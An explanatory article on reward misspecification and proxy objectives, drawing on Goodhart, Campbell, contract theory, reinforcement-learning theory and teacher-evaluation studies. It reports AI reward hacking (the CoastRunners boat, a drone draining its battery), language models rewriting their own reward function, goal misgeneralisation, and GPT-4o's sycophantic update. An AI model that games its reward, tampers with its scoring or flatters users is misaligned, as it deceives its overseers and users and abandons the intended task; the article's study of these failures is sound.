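# Reward misspecification and proxy objectives: how hidden ambiguity in written rewards shapes behaviour

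## Rewards, goals and proxies

A written reward is any explicit rule that scores behaviour. It can be a bonus scheme, a test-score target, an instruction, or code that gives a computer program points while it learns. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between such a rule and what its author wants. The term comes from AI research, but schools and companies have had the same problem for much longer.

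Suppose a city council wants its weaker pupils to get better at mathematics, and agrees to pay a tutoring company £300 for each pupil who passes a test. The one-page contract leaves the tutors to work out several things, including when results count. If the council looks only at the June test, the tutors drill past papers through May; if it also pays for pupils who pass again a year later, they teach methods that pupils will remember. The tutors also have to work out whose results count. If they answer only for the pupils they enrol, they will enrol those already close to the pass mark, but if they answer for the whole school, they will look for pupils far below it. If the test reuses old questions, rehearsing the answers is the quickest way to a pass, whereas with new questions each year the tutors have to teach the underlying mathematics. The contract also doesn't specify what pupils may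 give up for a pass. If nothing else matters to the council, the tutors take pupils out of music and history; if it cares about those lessons too, they teach after school.

Tutors who behave in any of these ways could claim in good faith to be following the contract. They have different readings of it. A reading is one way of filling in what a written reward leaves open.

The council is invented, but similar contracts have existed. Hall and Stucker (1971), in *Performance Contracting in Education*, reported that nearly 100 American school districts had tried paying outside firms according to pupils' measured achievement in reading and mathematics. They thought the method's future depended partly on whether test scores were an appropriate way to define the aims of education.

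### Reward functions, policies and optimisers

The most exact vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. For chess, it can be as short as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, so a chess program's policy gives a move for every position. An optimiser searches for a policy with the highest total reward over time, averaged over chance outcomes. In machine learning, the optimiser is a training algorithm, which tries out behaviour and shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. A tutoring company that compares teaching methods by the number of passes they produce is also an optimiser.

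Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook is the standard one in the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number. *Goals and Rewards*, a set of reading notes on the textbook, warns that a designer who rewards a chess program for capturing pieces as well as winning may end up with a program that captures pieces and loses the game. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the assumptions that the field ought to relax. The dispute has limited relevance for the council, because even if some number would capture everything it wants from its tutors, nobody has written that number down.

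The intended objective is what the person writing a reward wants, including anything they left unstated. Researchers call this the true reward in formal work. A proxy is a quantity that someone rewards in its place. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that proxies in AI have two main origins: designers write them by hand, or a program infers them from people's potentially noisy and inconsistent judgements of its behaviour.

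*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts a proxy reward as misspecified when it does not preserve the intended objective's order of preference. The council would rather have a pupil who understands fractions and misses the pass by one mark than a pupil who has memorised the answers and passes. The contract reverses that order, because it pays £300 for the memoriser and nothing for the pupil who understands.

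*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* instead measures the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward, averaged over the situations a policy actually reaches. The measures can disagree. If a reward is double the intended one everywhere, the gap may be large, but the reward still ranks outcomes in the intended order, and a program that maximises it does what its author hoped. Order is probably the better guide, but it is incomplete because, when outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the rewards also affect which gambles a policy takes.

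### The CoastRunners boat

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the standard AI example. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a speedboat racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing and used it as the reward.

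The program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timing each lap to hit all three just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the program still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The same score had worked well enough for human players, presumably because people who sit down to a racing game already want to finish the race. The training algorithm received only the points. Retellings sometimes omit that the score came with the game. DeepMind (2020), another AI company, describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. By OpenAI's own account, its researchers added nothing and used a score that someone else had written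 for another purpose.

Clark and Amodei also noted that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well. The boat example is good evidence that this failure can happen, but because it is a single case from one game, it provides hardly any evidence of how often it does.

### Kerr, Campbell and Goodhart

Managers, social scientists and economists had described versions of the problem about forty years earlier. People now tend to quote them interchangeably, although they made different claims.

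In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated 1995), the management scholar Steven Kerr observes that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, "or at least pretend to". He complains that organisations reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, a lesson the editor of the 1995 version summarised as "it's the reward system, stupid!" Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but reward research.

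Nearly twenty years after Kerr's paper, Boettger and Greer (1994) defended some of the organisations he had called fouled up. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, they argued that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding A while hoping for B can be a sound way to do it. If they are right, an outsider cannot tell from the bonus scheme alone whether it is a mistake or a deliberate balance, and has to know something about what its author wanted before calling the reward misspecified.

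In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His police example shows both kinds of damage. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Officers made the statistic inaccurate when they did not record complaints until they had solved them. They also distorted criminal justice itself by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence in exchange for confessions to other burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

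Campbell also described a real case like that of the invented tutors. In Texarkana, one of the places that experimented with performance contracts, the firms' pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores, and an outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that one test. Most observers found this scandalous, but it is hard to refute as a reading of the contract. Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, and that problems began when the scores became the goal.

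Goodhart's law began as a remark about money. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, recounts in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that around 1970 he and a colleague found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The finding suggested that interest rates alone could control money growth, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending. After the controls were lifted in 1971, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. Goodhart attributes much of this to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits as they had not done before, though critics blamed lax policy. Similar relationships became unreliable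 in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart made the point in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. As usually stated, the law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it to control something. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions that were in place when the data were collected. This case differs from those of the tutors and the police because nobody was trying to score well on a measure of broad money.

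Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her essay on audit in British universities. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, observe that writers have stretched the law, perhaps until its meaning is ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably formulated the idea first.

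### Misspecification, hacking, tampering and misgeneralisation

Misspecification, one of several overlapping terms in AI research, is a fault in the rule that exists before anyone acts on it. The council's contract was misspecified when the council signed it, and would have remained so even if every tutor had taught conscientiously and ignored the loopholes.

Reward hacking is behaviour in which an agent scores well on the written reward in a way that fails the intended objective. Many authors call the same thing "specification gaming". The boat in the lagoon is one example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another, in which a drone earns reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks that exploit a flawed score, as in CoastRunners, from hacks that exploit a loosely built environment.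 A program that wins at noughts and crosses by playing a move so far away that its opponent's software crashes is exploiting the environment. Rewarding a win was reasonable, so the sensible fix is to change the game. The distinction is not sharp, because the reward and the rules of the environment specify the task together.

In reward tampering, the agent interferes with whatever produces or records the reward, as a tutor does by altering answer sheets after a test. Denison and colleagues (2024) tested for this by training language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, notes that this happened in less than one percent of cases in new settings and that further training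 did not eliminate it. It adds that the training sequence was artificial and may have no natural equivalent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats tampering with an evaluator as a way of exploiting a bad proxy, alongside flattery and long-windedness. Treating tampering separately is useful in practice because a better proxy does not stop an agent from changing the recorded reward.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from the other problems in this section because the reward is correct. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Langosco and colleagues (2022), who describe an agent that, in unfamiliar conditions, "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal". In one of their demonstrations, a program was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a platform game's level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ran skilfully past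 it to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the rewards could not determine which goal the program learned. There is some case for calling this misspecification too, with the fault in the choice of training levels, but rewriting the reward would not have helped, whereas varying the coin's position probably would have.

The cases can be roughly told apart by the score during a failure. In reward hacking, the score is high and the scoring rule has worked as written. In tampering, the score is high because the agent has interfered with it. In goal misgeneralisation, the score is low, or would be if it were still being computed, although *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that one semi-formal definition sets no threshold for a low score. Recognising hacking therefore requires evidence besides the score,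 which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* tells engineers to log the real measures of a task separately from the reward used in training.

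## Why written rewards leave part of the goal unsaid

The council could have written a longer contract that set a date for a retest, required new questions each year and kept tutors away from music lessons. Better drafting fixes faults like these. But economists and legal scholars who study contracts argue that even a careful author with unlimited space will leave out part of the goal.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this claim to reward functions. They begin with the ideal of a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what a worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align the worker's incentives perfectly with the employer's goal. A reward function with the right number for every action in every situation would do the same for a program. In practice, people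 can hardly ever write either one, for much the same reasons.

### Why nobody writes the complete contract

Authors usually care about more things than they can list. The council wants passes, but it also wants pupils who understand fractions and don't come to hate the subject, and it probably has views on homework that nobody has asked about. Working out all these wishes takes effort and writing them down takes more, so a sensible drafter stops when another clause would take more effort than it is likely to save. Engineers do the same when they knowingly leave some contingencies out of a reward function.

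Reward designers also fail to foresee some situations, as people do when they write contracts. A contract might require only that a farmer deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, but the parties probably don't intend the farmer to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

Some things that matter cannot usefully go into a contract because no enforcer could check them. A head teacher may see that a tutor has made a nervous child braver, but she could not prove it to a court, so a bonus for it would mainly produce disputes. Economists call such things non-contractible. The counterpart in AI is a reward that engineers would like to use but cannot get a program to learn from with any known technique.

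Finally, the people who write a reward have often not decided what they want. The councillors may never have discussed how many music lessons a pass is worth. Sometimes people leave a term open on purpose. If they expect to know more later, it can be better to renegotiate the term then, or let a court settle it, than to fix it now.

A contract may also stay incomplete because one side prefers it that way. A tutoring company that knows the test reuses old questions has no reason to suggest a clause covering that. This reason applies less well to written rewards, since nobody bargains with a program over its reward.

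Cost and lack of foresight make a full list impractical, but a short rule can still work well if the things it omits stay roughly the same while someone pursues the reward. Goods that no one can verify and wishes that people haven't settled are harder to deal with, because more drafting doesn't remove them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that "reward misspecification is not an accident; it is routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their argument makes that plausible, but it rests on an analogy, and they did not measure how large the gaps in real reward functions are.

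### Silence, ambiguity, vagueness and error

An author can leave something unsaid in several ways, and they need different repairs.

A written reward omits part of the goal when none of its terms depend on that part. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot earns reward for moving boxes across a room. The robot learns the job in an empty room, but later a vase of water stands in its path. The reward includes nothing about vases, so the robot continues along its path and knocks the vase over.

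Wording is ambiguous when it has more than one distinct reading. If a school with a pass rate of 50 percent promises to raise it "by 10 percent", the target may be 55 percent or 60 percent. Asking the author usually settles which one was meant.

A vague term has clear cases on both sides and no definite line between them. A bonus for "helpful" tutors plainly goes to one who explains a hard problem, not one who reads the newspaper. It is less clear whether it should go to a tutor who gives so many hints that the pupil never has to think. Asking whoever wrote the rule may not help, because they may have no line in mind either. A numerical threshold would draw a line, but tutors would then aim just above it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call words like "helpful" thick concepts, because they mix description with evaluation. To judge whether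 an act was helpful, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and decide whether the act advanced it.

An error is wording that is clear but wrong. If a clerk types 4 instead of 40 as the pass mark in a contract, the contract can be read only one way, which is not what anyone intended.

Leaving something out of a reward function has the same effect as deciding that it is worthless. A contract that doesn't mention vases leaves open what a worker owes for breaking one. But a reward function returns a number for every situation it covers, including those its author never imagined, so if no term refers to vases, breaking one carries no penalty. The pea contract is somewhat similar. Read literally, it implies a definite answer about the hurricane, and whether to call that answer an error or treat the contract as silent depends on how literally one reads it.

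### What fills the gaps in human contracts

Suppose a firm hires a person to carry the boxes and pays her per box, and her contract doesn't mention vases. She will still walk round the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by noting that a contract includes terms implied by law and custom as well as the written ones. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they sign, so the employer can rely on her to avoid obvious damage, and she can rely on not having to finish the job if the employer locks her out.

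Courts fill gaps in a contract formally, once there is a dispute. Workers fill them earlier and with less effort by following norms, mostly in their own heads. Renegotiation lets the parties write a new term when they learn something, although the worker may want payment for agreeing to it, and the two bargain from the terms of the old contract. Economists add that somebody must have the authority to decide whatever a contract leaves open. In the standard theory, joint profit is highest when that authority goes to the party whose unspecified decisions affect that profit most.

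None of this reaches the robot automatically, because nobody can fine or shame it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward. They consider programming in a list of norms as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the carrier should probably let the vase break. If the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict what a particular community would condemn and that assign negative value to doing it.

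The vase example makes people seem more reliable at filling gaps in instructions than they are, because nearly everyone agrees that a vase shouldn't be broken. The contractors in Texarkana taught students the answers to the test despite norms against it and the risk to their reputations.

### How much a reward can convey

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use information theory to measure how much of a goal a written reward captures. Their measure is the mutual information I(r*; r̂) between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂, which is the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers.

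Suppose the designer sends a message with a fixed length of k bits, and the proxy depends on the true reward only through that message. Then

k ≥ I(r*; r̂).

A message of k bits can take only 2^k values, so it holds at most k bits of information. Everything the proxy contains about the goal came through the message, so the proxy shares no more information with the goal than with the message, and therefore at most k bits. If the message's length can vary with its content, its average length must be at least I − log₂(I + 1) − log₂ e bits, where I is the mutual information between the goal and the proxy. For 1,000 bits of mutual information, that is about 989 bits.

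Suppose the council has privately settled four yes-or-no questions: whether later results count, whether the whole school counts, whether the test must be new and whether tutors may use music lessons. To the tutors, all sixteen combinations of answers look equally likely. A contract that conveys all four answers needs at least four bits. A two-bit contract leaves open, on average, the equivalent of at least four equally likely combinations.

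The bound is mild by itself. Thirty such yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers, but thirty bits are enough to record the answers chosen, and a page of plain text takes up about 20,000 bits. The council's main difficulty is thinking of the questions. Showing that real goals do not fit into practical rewards requires a further argument that the goals contain an enormous amount of information. Marklund and colleagues offer one, under strong assumptions, in a theorem about catastrophic outcomes.

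The measure also counts only what was uncertain beforehand. If everybody already knows that the council doesn't want pupils hurt, leaving this out of the message loses no information, as long as whoever builds the reward uses that knowledge. Norms let people write shorter contracts in much the same way.

The bound applies to a reward that a designer specifies once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could do better by updating the reward continually, giving feedback on what they see the agent do and letting it ask about outcomes it is unsure of. An agent may also learn what people want by observing the world, because people have already arranged much of it to suit themselves. For example, an intact vase in a busy corridor is some evidence that passers-by have been careful not to break it.

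### Specification uncertainty

A later paper by the same three researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, separates two kinds of uncertainty a designer may have. Empirical uncertainty concerns how the world works, such as whether pupils who cram in May remember anything a year later. Specification uncertainty remains when the designer has all the facts but has not yet put in the time and effort to write everything down. Someone who knows exactly how a school arranges its timetable may still be unsure, before she starts programming, which program would reproduce it.

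The paper treats preferences in the same way. A designer with almost no time to specify them doesn't know which of a range of candidate reward functions is right. In the paper's model, this is the only source of uncertainty about the true reward.

Other researchers commonly treat the uncertainty as the agent's. The three authors prefer to treat it as the designer's, because designers often choose the agent's initial beliefs. When they do, those beliefs are part of the system being evaluated, so they are a poor standard for evaluating it.

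Specification uncertainty explains how someone with a definite goal and all the relevant facts can still write a bad reward. It assumes that people could, in principle, state their preferences fully given enough time. The undecided councillors meet that assumption only if a long enough meeting would settle the matter.

### Whether a single number could express the goal

Even with unlimited time, an author may be unable to express the goal in the form of reward they are using. Most reward functions in reinforcement learning are Markov, meaning the reward depends on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can capture certain tasks.

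"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways of describing a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of possible sequences of events. Each can describe tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. The agent may go up, down, left or right as long as it keeps to one direction, but no reward based on position and movement makes those four policies better than all others.

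As a smaller example of the same kind, suppose the council wants a tutor to teach algebra one week and geometry the other, in either order. It pays a₁ for algebra or g₁ for geometry in the first week, and a₂ or g₂ in the second. Both acceptable orders should earn the maximum, M, so a₁ + g₂ = M and g₁ + a₂ = M, and the four payments add up to 2M. Teaching algebra twice earns a₁ + a₂ and teaching geometry twice earns g₁ + g₂. These two totals use the same four payments, so they also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and the tutor earns as much for teaching the same subject in both weeks as for teaching one of each.

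The council can solve this by making the second week's pay depend on what the tutor taught in the first, which adds the relevant history to the description of the situation. The impossibility therefore depends on how the situation is described, although whoever writes the reward may not know in advance which parts of the past to include.

Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four situations and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward could express some of the tasks, and the number of such tasks rose when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks may not resemble anything that people want, however. Another result, closer to the situation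 of someone writing a real reward, is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Someone who doesn't know where an agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a correct reward, even if the goal is clear.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when Sutton's hypothesis holds. They start from preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents those preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory.

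- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, then a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B when the alternative is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

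Together the axioms imply that the value of a history is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t is its first step and h is the rest. The algebra and geometry task violates the fifth axiom because the better topic for the second week depends on the topic of the first. In the formula, the first week's topic can only multiply the difference in value between the two second-week options by γ(t), which is never negative, so it cannot reverse which option is better.

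Goals with a limit attached can violate independence. Suppose the council wants as many passes as possible, provided that pupils lose no more than two music lessons each on average. It will prefer a plan with 10 passes and no lost lessons to one with 20 passes and four lost lessons. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether each plan is carried out or nothing is done. The gamble on the 20-pass plan averages 10 passes and two lost lessons, which is within the limit, so the council prefers it to the gamble on the 10-pass plan, which averages five passes. Its preference has reversed, even though the alternative was the same in both gambles. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example. On their account, the hypothesis is true of only some goals, and even when an exact reward exists, someone still has to find it.

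### Chess, learned rewards and capable readers

Chess is an exception. Van Roy (2025) observes in *Reward Learning* that the usual reward for wins and losses states exactly what a player who cares only about winning wants. Such a player protects the queen only as a means to winning. Chess has far more positions than anyone could list, but its goal is easy to state because the rules already define winning. A complicated environment therefore does not by itself make a goal hard to state. The same reward would be wrong for a parent who is playing a six-year-old and wants a close game and a cheerful child.

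A program can also learn its reward from people. In one common method, people compare two short stretches of behaviour and choose the better one, and a computer fits a reward function whose totals predict their choices. People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to say what makes it good, so the method can capture wishes that no author could have written down. The answers are still a finite message, so the information bound applies to them too. If the researchers fix the pairs in advance, each answer adds at most one bit.

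People's choices also leave unclear whether they value something for itself or for what it leads to. Someone choosing between two cars considers how well each will age, and someone comparing two clips of a game considers where the player is heading. Van Roy describes a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The reward learned from people's choices treated progress up the ladder as valuable in itself, and the program stopped at the top rung. A newer method tries to separate the two kinds of value by scoring each clip on its own rewards plus the value a person would expect after it ends. That removes one source of ambiguity, though the person's idea of the situation may still differ from the program's.

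A capable reader might not need much of this spelled out. A person needs no clause about vases, and a good enough language model may not need one either. This argument is strong when the written reward is incomplete or ambiguous and the relevant norms are widely shared, though how well current models infer what is meant has to be tested. It is weaker when the author has not yet formed a wish, because there is nothing to infer. A reader can also understand a wish without acting on it. For example, a tutor who rehearses old questions may know that the council would object. And a training algorithm uses only the scores, even if the policy it is training could have worked out what the author meant.

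### Whether there is a true reward to miss

These arguments all assume that there is a definite goal which the written reward fails to capture. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that there always is one. They think people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that sometimes the values have no common scale. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without finding the two equally good. If the options were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one should settle the choice, but often it wouldn't.

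Such preferences violate completeness, so no single-number reward represents them exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. If they are right, more time will not always remove specification uncertainty, because sometimes there is no settled preference to write down.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated and agreed by the people affected. This avoids assuming that all values can be measured on a single scale. But people still have to write or interpret those standards, and "good assistant" is at least as vague as "helpful", so the problem of incomplete writing remains largely unsolved. The paper also accepts that learned rewards can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one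 another.

The objection weakens the idea of misspecification less than it first appears to, because incomplete preferences still contain many firm comparisons. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, preferred a boat that circled and caught fire to one that finished the race. A reward that reverses a comparison its author does make is still misspecified. When a reward ranks two options that its author has never managed to compare, it doesn't contradict the author's preferences, but it still affects what happens. For example, the council's contract gives tutors a reason to take time from music lessons, whether or not the council has ever weighed music against passes.

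## Time horizon: when results are counted

The council's contract left open whether a pass in June was enough or pupils had to pass again a year later. For any written reward, whoever adds up the results has to settle this, by stopping at some point or giving later results less weight. The horizon is the period over which results count, together with the weight given to later results relative to earlier ones.

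### Discount factors, cut-offs and reporting dates

In reinforcement learning, the horizon usually depends on a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a reward that arrives after t steps has weight γ^t. The program tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose a program can have 10 points now or 20 points after 100 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the later reward is multiplied by about 0.37, making it worth 7.3 points, so the program takes the 10. At γ = 0.999, the multiplier is about 0.90 and the later reward is worth 18.1 points, so the program waits. The two options are equally good at a γ of about 0.993. An engineer could easily pick a value above or below 0.993 without having this choice in mind.

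A program's time horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, the sum of the weights on all rewards. That is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. In both cases, a reward that far away still has about 37 percent of its full weight, so the horizon isn't a cut-off. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The horizon in real time depends on the length of a step. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps, which is about ten seconds for a program that acts ten times a second and about three months for one that acts once a day. If an engineer makes a program act twice as often without changing γ, its horizon in seconds halves.

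People sometimes choose the discount factor, γ, for reasons other than how much they think the future matters. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that several researchers have treated discounting as a tool to help programs learn. Someone who picks γ for that reason also sets a time horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

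Results may also count in full until a task ends and not at all afterward, as with a contract that pays only for the June test. Companies' reporting dates recur, so a manager who doesn't want a cost to count this quarter can often push it into the next one.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

A school that cares about lasting knowledge can still have good reason to reward teachers for results on an end-of-course exam, as long as the teachers whose students do well on it also teach things that last. This is hard to check at most universities, because strong students may seek out particular teachers and weak ones may drop the subject. It is easier to check at the United States Air Force Academy, where the registrar randomly assigns students to sections of compulsory courses, and a student who had a poor calculus teacher still has to take more mathematics and engineering.

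Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. They focused on introductory calculus, where every professor follows the same syllabus and gives the same exams in the same period. Each professor marks a particular question for all students, so a lenient marker cannot raise only their own students' grades. Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's value added, meaning how much better or worse the professor's students did than their earlier scores and backgrounds would predict, both in the calculus course and in the later courses that require it.

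Carrell and West ranked calculus professors by their effect on students' scores in calculus and by their effect on scores in later courses. On either measure, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised scores by about 0.05 of a standard deviation. But professors who did well on one measure tended not to do well on the other, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.68. The professor who ranked last for later courses ranked seventh for calculus.

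Student evaluations followed the early results. Their rank correlation was 0.36 with value added in calculus and −0.31 with value added in later courses. This makes some sense, because students normally rate a course before taking the ones that depend on it. A university that promotes people on their evaluations is therefore also judging teaching over a short horizon.

The evidence that the two kinds of teaching conflict is weaker than suggested by the correlation of −0.68, which comes from ranking uncertain estimates for individual professors. The direct estimate of how the two effects vary together is negative but not statistically significant, and it implies a correlation of only about −0.15. Two other patterns were significant. Professors with more than three years' experience had lower value added in calculus and higher value added in later courses, and student evaluations were related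 to the two measures in opposite directions. In the 2008 version of the paper, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West described evaluations only as poor predictors of later achievement.

The study also cannot establish why this happened. All the professors receive a copy of the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that less experienced ones may keep closely to what it tests while others teach more broadly. Experienced professors' students may also have worked harder afterwards to make up for a disappointing calculus grade, they note, in which case the later results would not be a sign of better teaching.

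### Teachers' effects in adulthood

Research on younger children gives a more favourable picture of test scores. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked the school records of about a million children in a large American city to tax records from their early adulthood. They asked whether teachers who raise test scores also improve their pupils' later lives or only teach to the test.

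Children who spent one year with a teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores were 0.82 percentage points more likely to be in college at age 20, when the average attendance rate was 37 percent. They also earned 1.3 percent more at age 28 and were less likely to become parents as teenagers.

Schools might have assigned better teachers to children who would have done well anyway, so Chetty and colleagues also used a second method. When a strong teacher leaves a school, the next year's class gets weaker teaching on average, but should otherwise be similar to the class before it. Comparing successive classes gave a nearly identical effect on college attendance, 0.86 percentage points, although the estimates for earnings were too imprecise to be useful.

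Chetty and colleagues found that pupils lost most of their advantage in test scores within a few years, yet their adult earnings were about as high as the original gain in scores would have predicted. An evaluator who waited two or three years to be careful could have concluded that the teachers made little lasting difference. A longer horizon can therefore be more misleading than a short one if it ends after the early effect has faded but before the later one appears.

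Rothstein (2014), in *Revisiting the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced Chetty and colleagues' main findings in a new sample but found that changes of teacher coincided with changes in how well prepared the pupils were. When he adjusted for this, value-added scores showed moderate bias, and their association with adult outcomes depended heavily on which background factors he controlled for. Chetty and colleagues had checked for this problem and found that pupils' earlier scores and their parents' characteristics did not change with the teaching staff. The link to college attendance seems fairly likely to be real, but its size is less certain.

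If this study and the one at the academy are both roughly right, this may be because a rise in test scores has two parts. In an early draft from 2020, Michael Gilraine and Nolan Pope split teachers' value added into a part that persists into the following year and a part that doesn't. Pupils of teachers who were strong on the persistent part did substantially better in the long run. Schools can estimate the persistent part by judging this year's teacher on next year's test scores. In simulations in *Making Teaching Last* (Gilraine and Pope, 2021), policies based on this measure were about twice as effective as policies based on the usual one.

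On this account, test scores predict adult outcomes when teachers who raise them mostly do so by teaching things that last. They predict much less when teachers differ mainly in how closely they prepare students for one exam. That is plausible at the academy, where everyone has seen the exam in advance. The studies also differ in the students' ages and in the later results they measured, such as grades in an engineering course or earnings at 28.

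A score can predict adult outcomes on average and still misjudge many teachers. Chetty and colleagues measured only the part of a teacher's influence that accompanies higher scores, so a teacher who made pupils more persistent without raising their marks would look average. They also warned that value-added scores would remain useful for evaluating teachers only if the scores kept their predictive power once schools used them for that purpose. The scores might lose that power, because teachers whose jobs depend on them have a reason to inflate them.

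### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers tended to please users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. The answers flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

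OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this probably happened. During training, the company scores a model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The balance between these signals shapes the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

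An example with invented numbers shows how adding a second reward signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user feedback has a weight of w and the primary signal 1 − w, the candid answer scores 8 − 3w in total and the flattering one 6 + 3w. Training therefore favours flattery once w is above one third, even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

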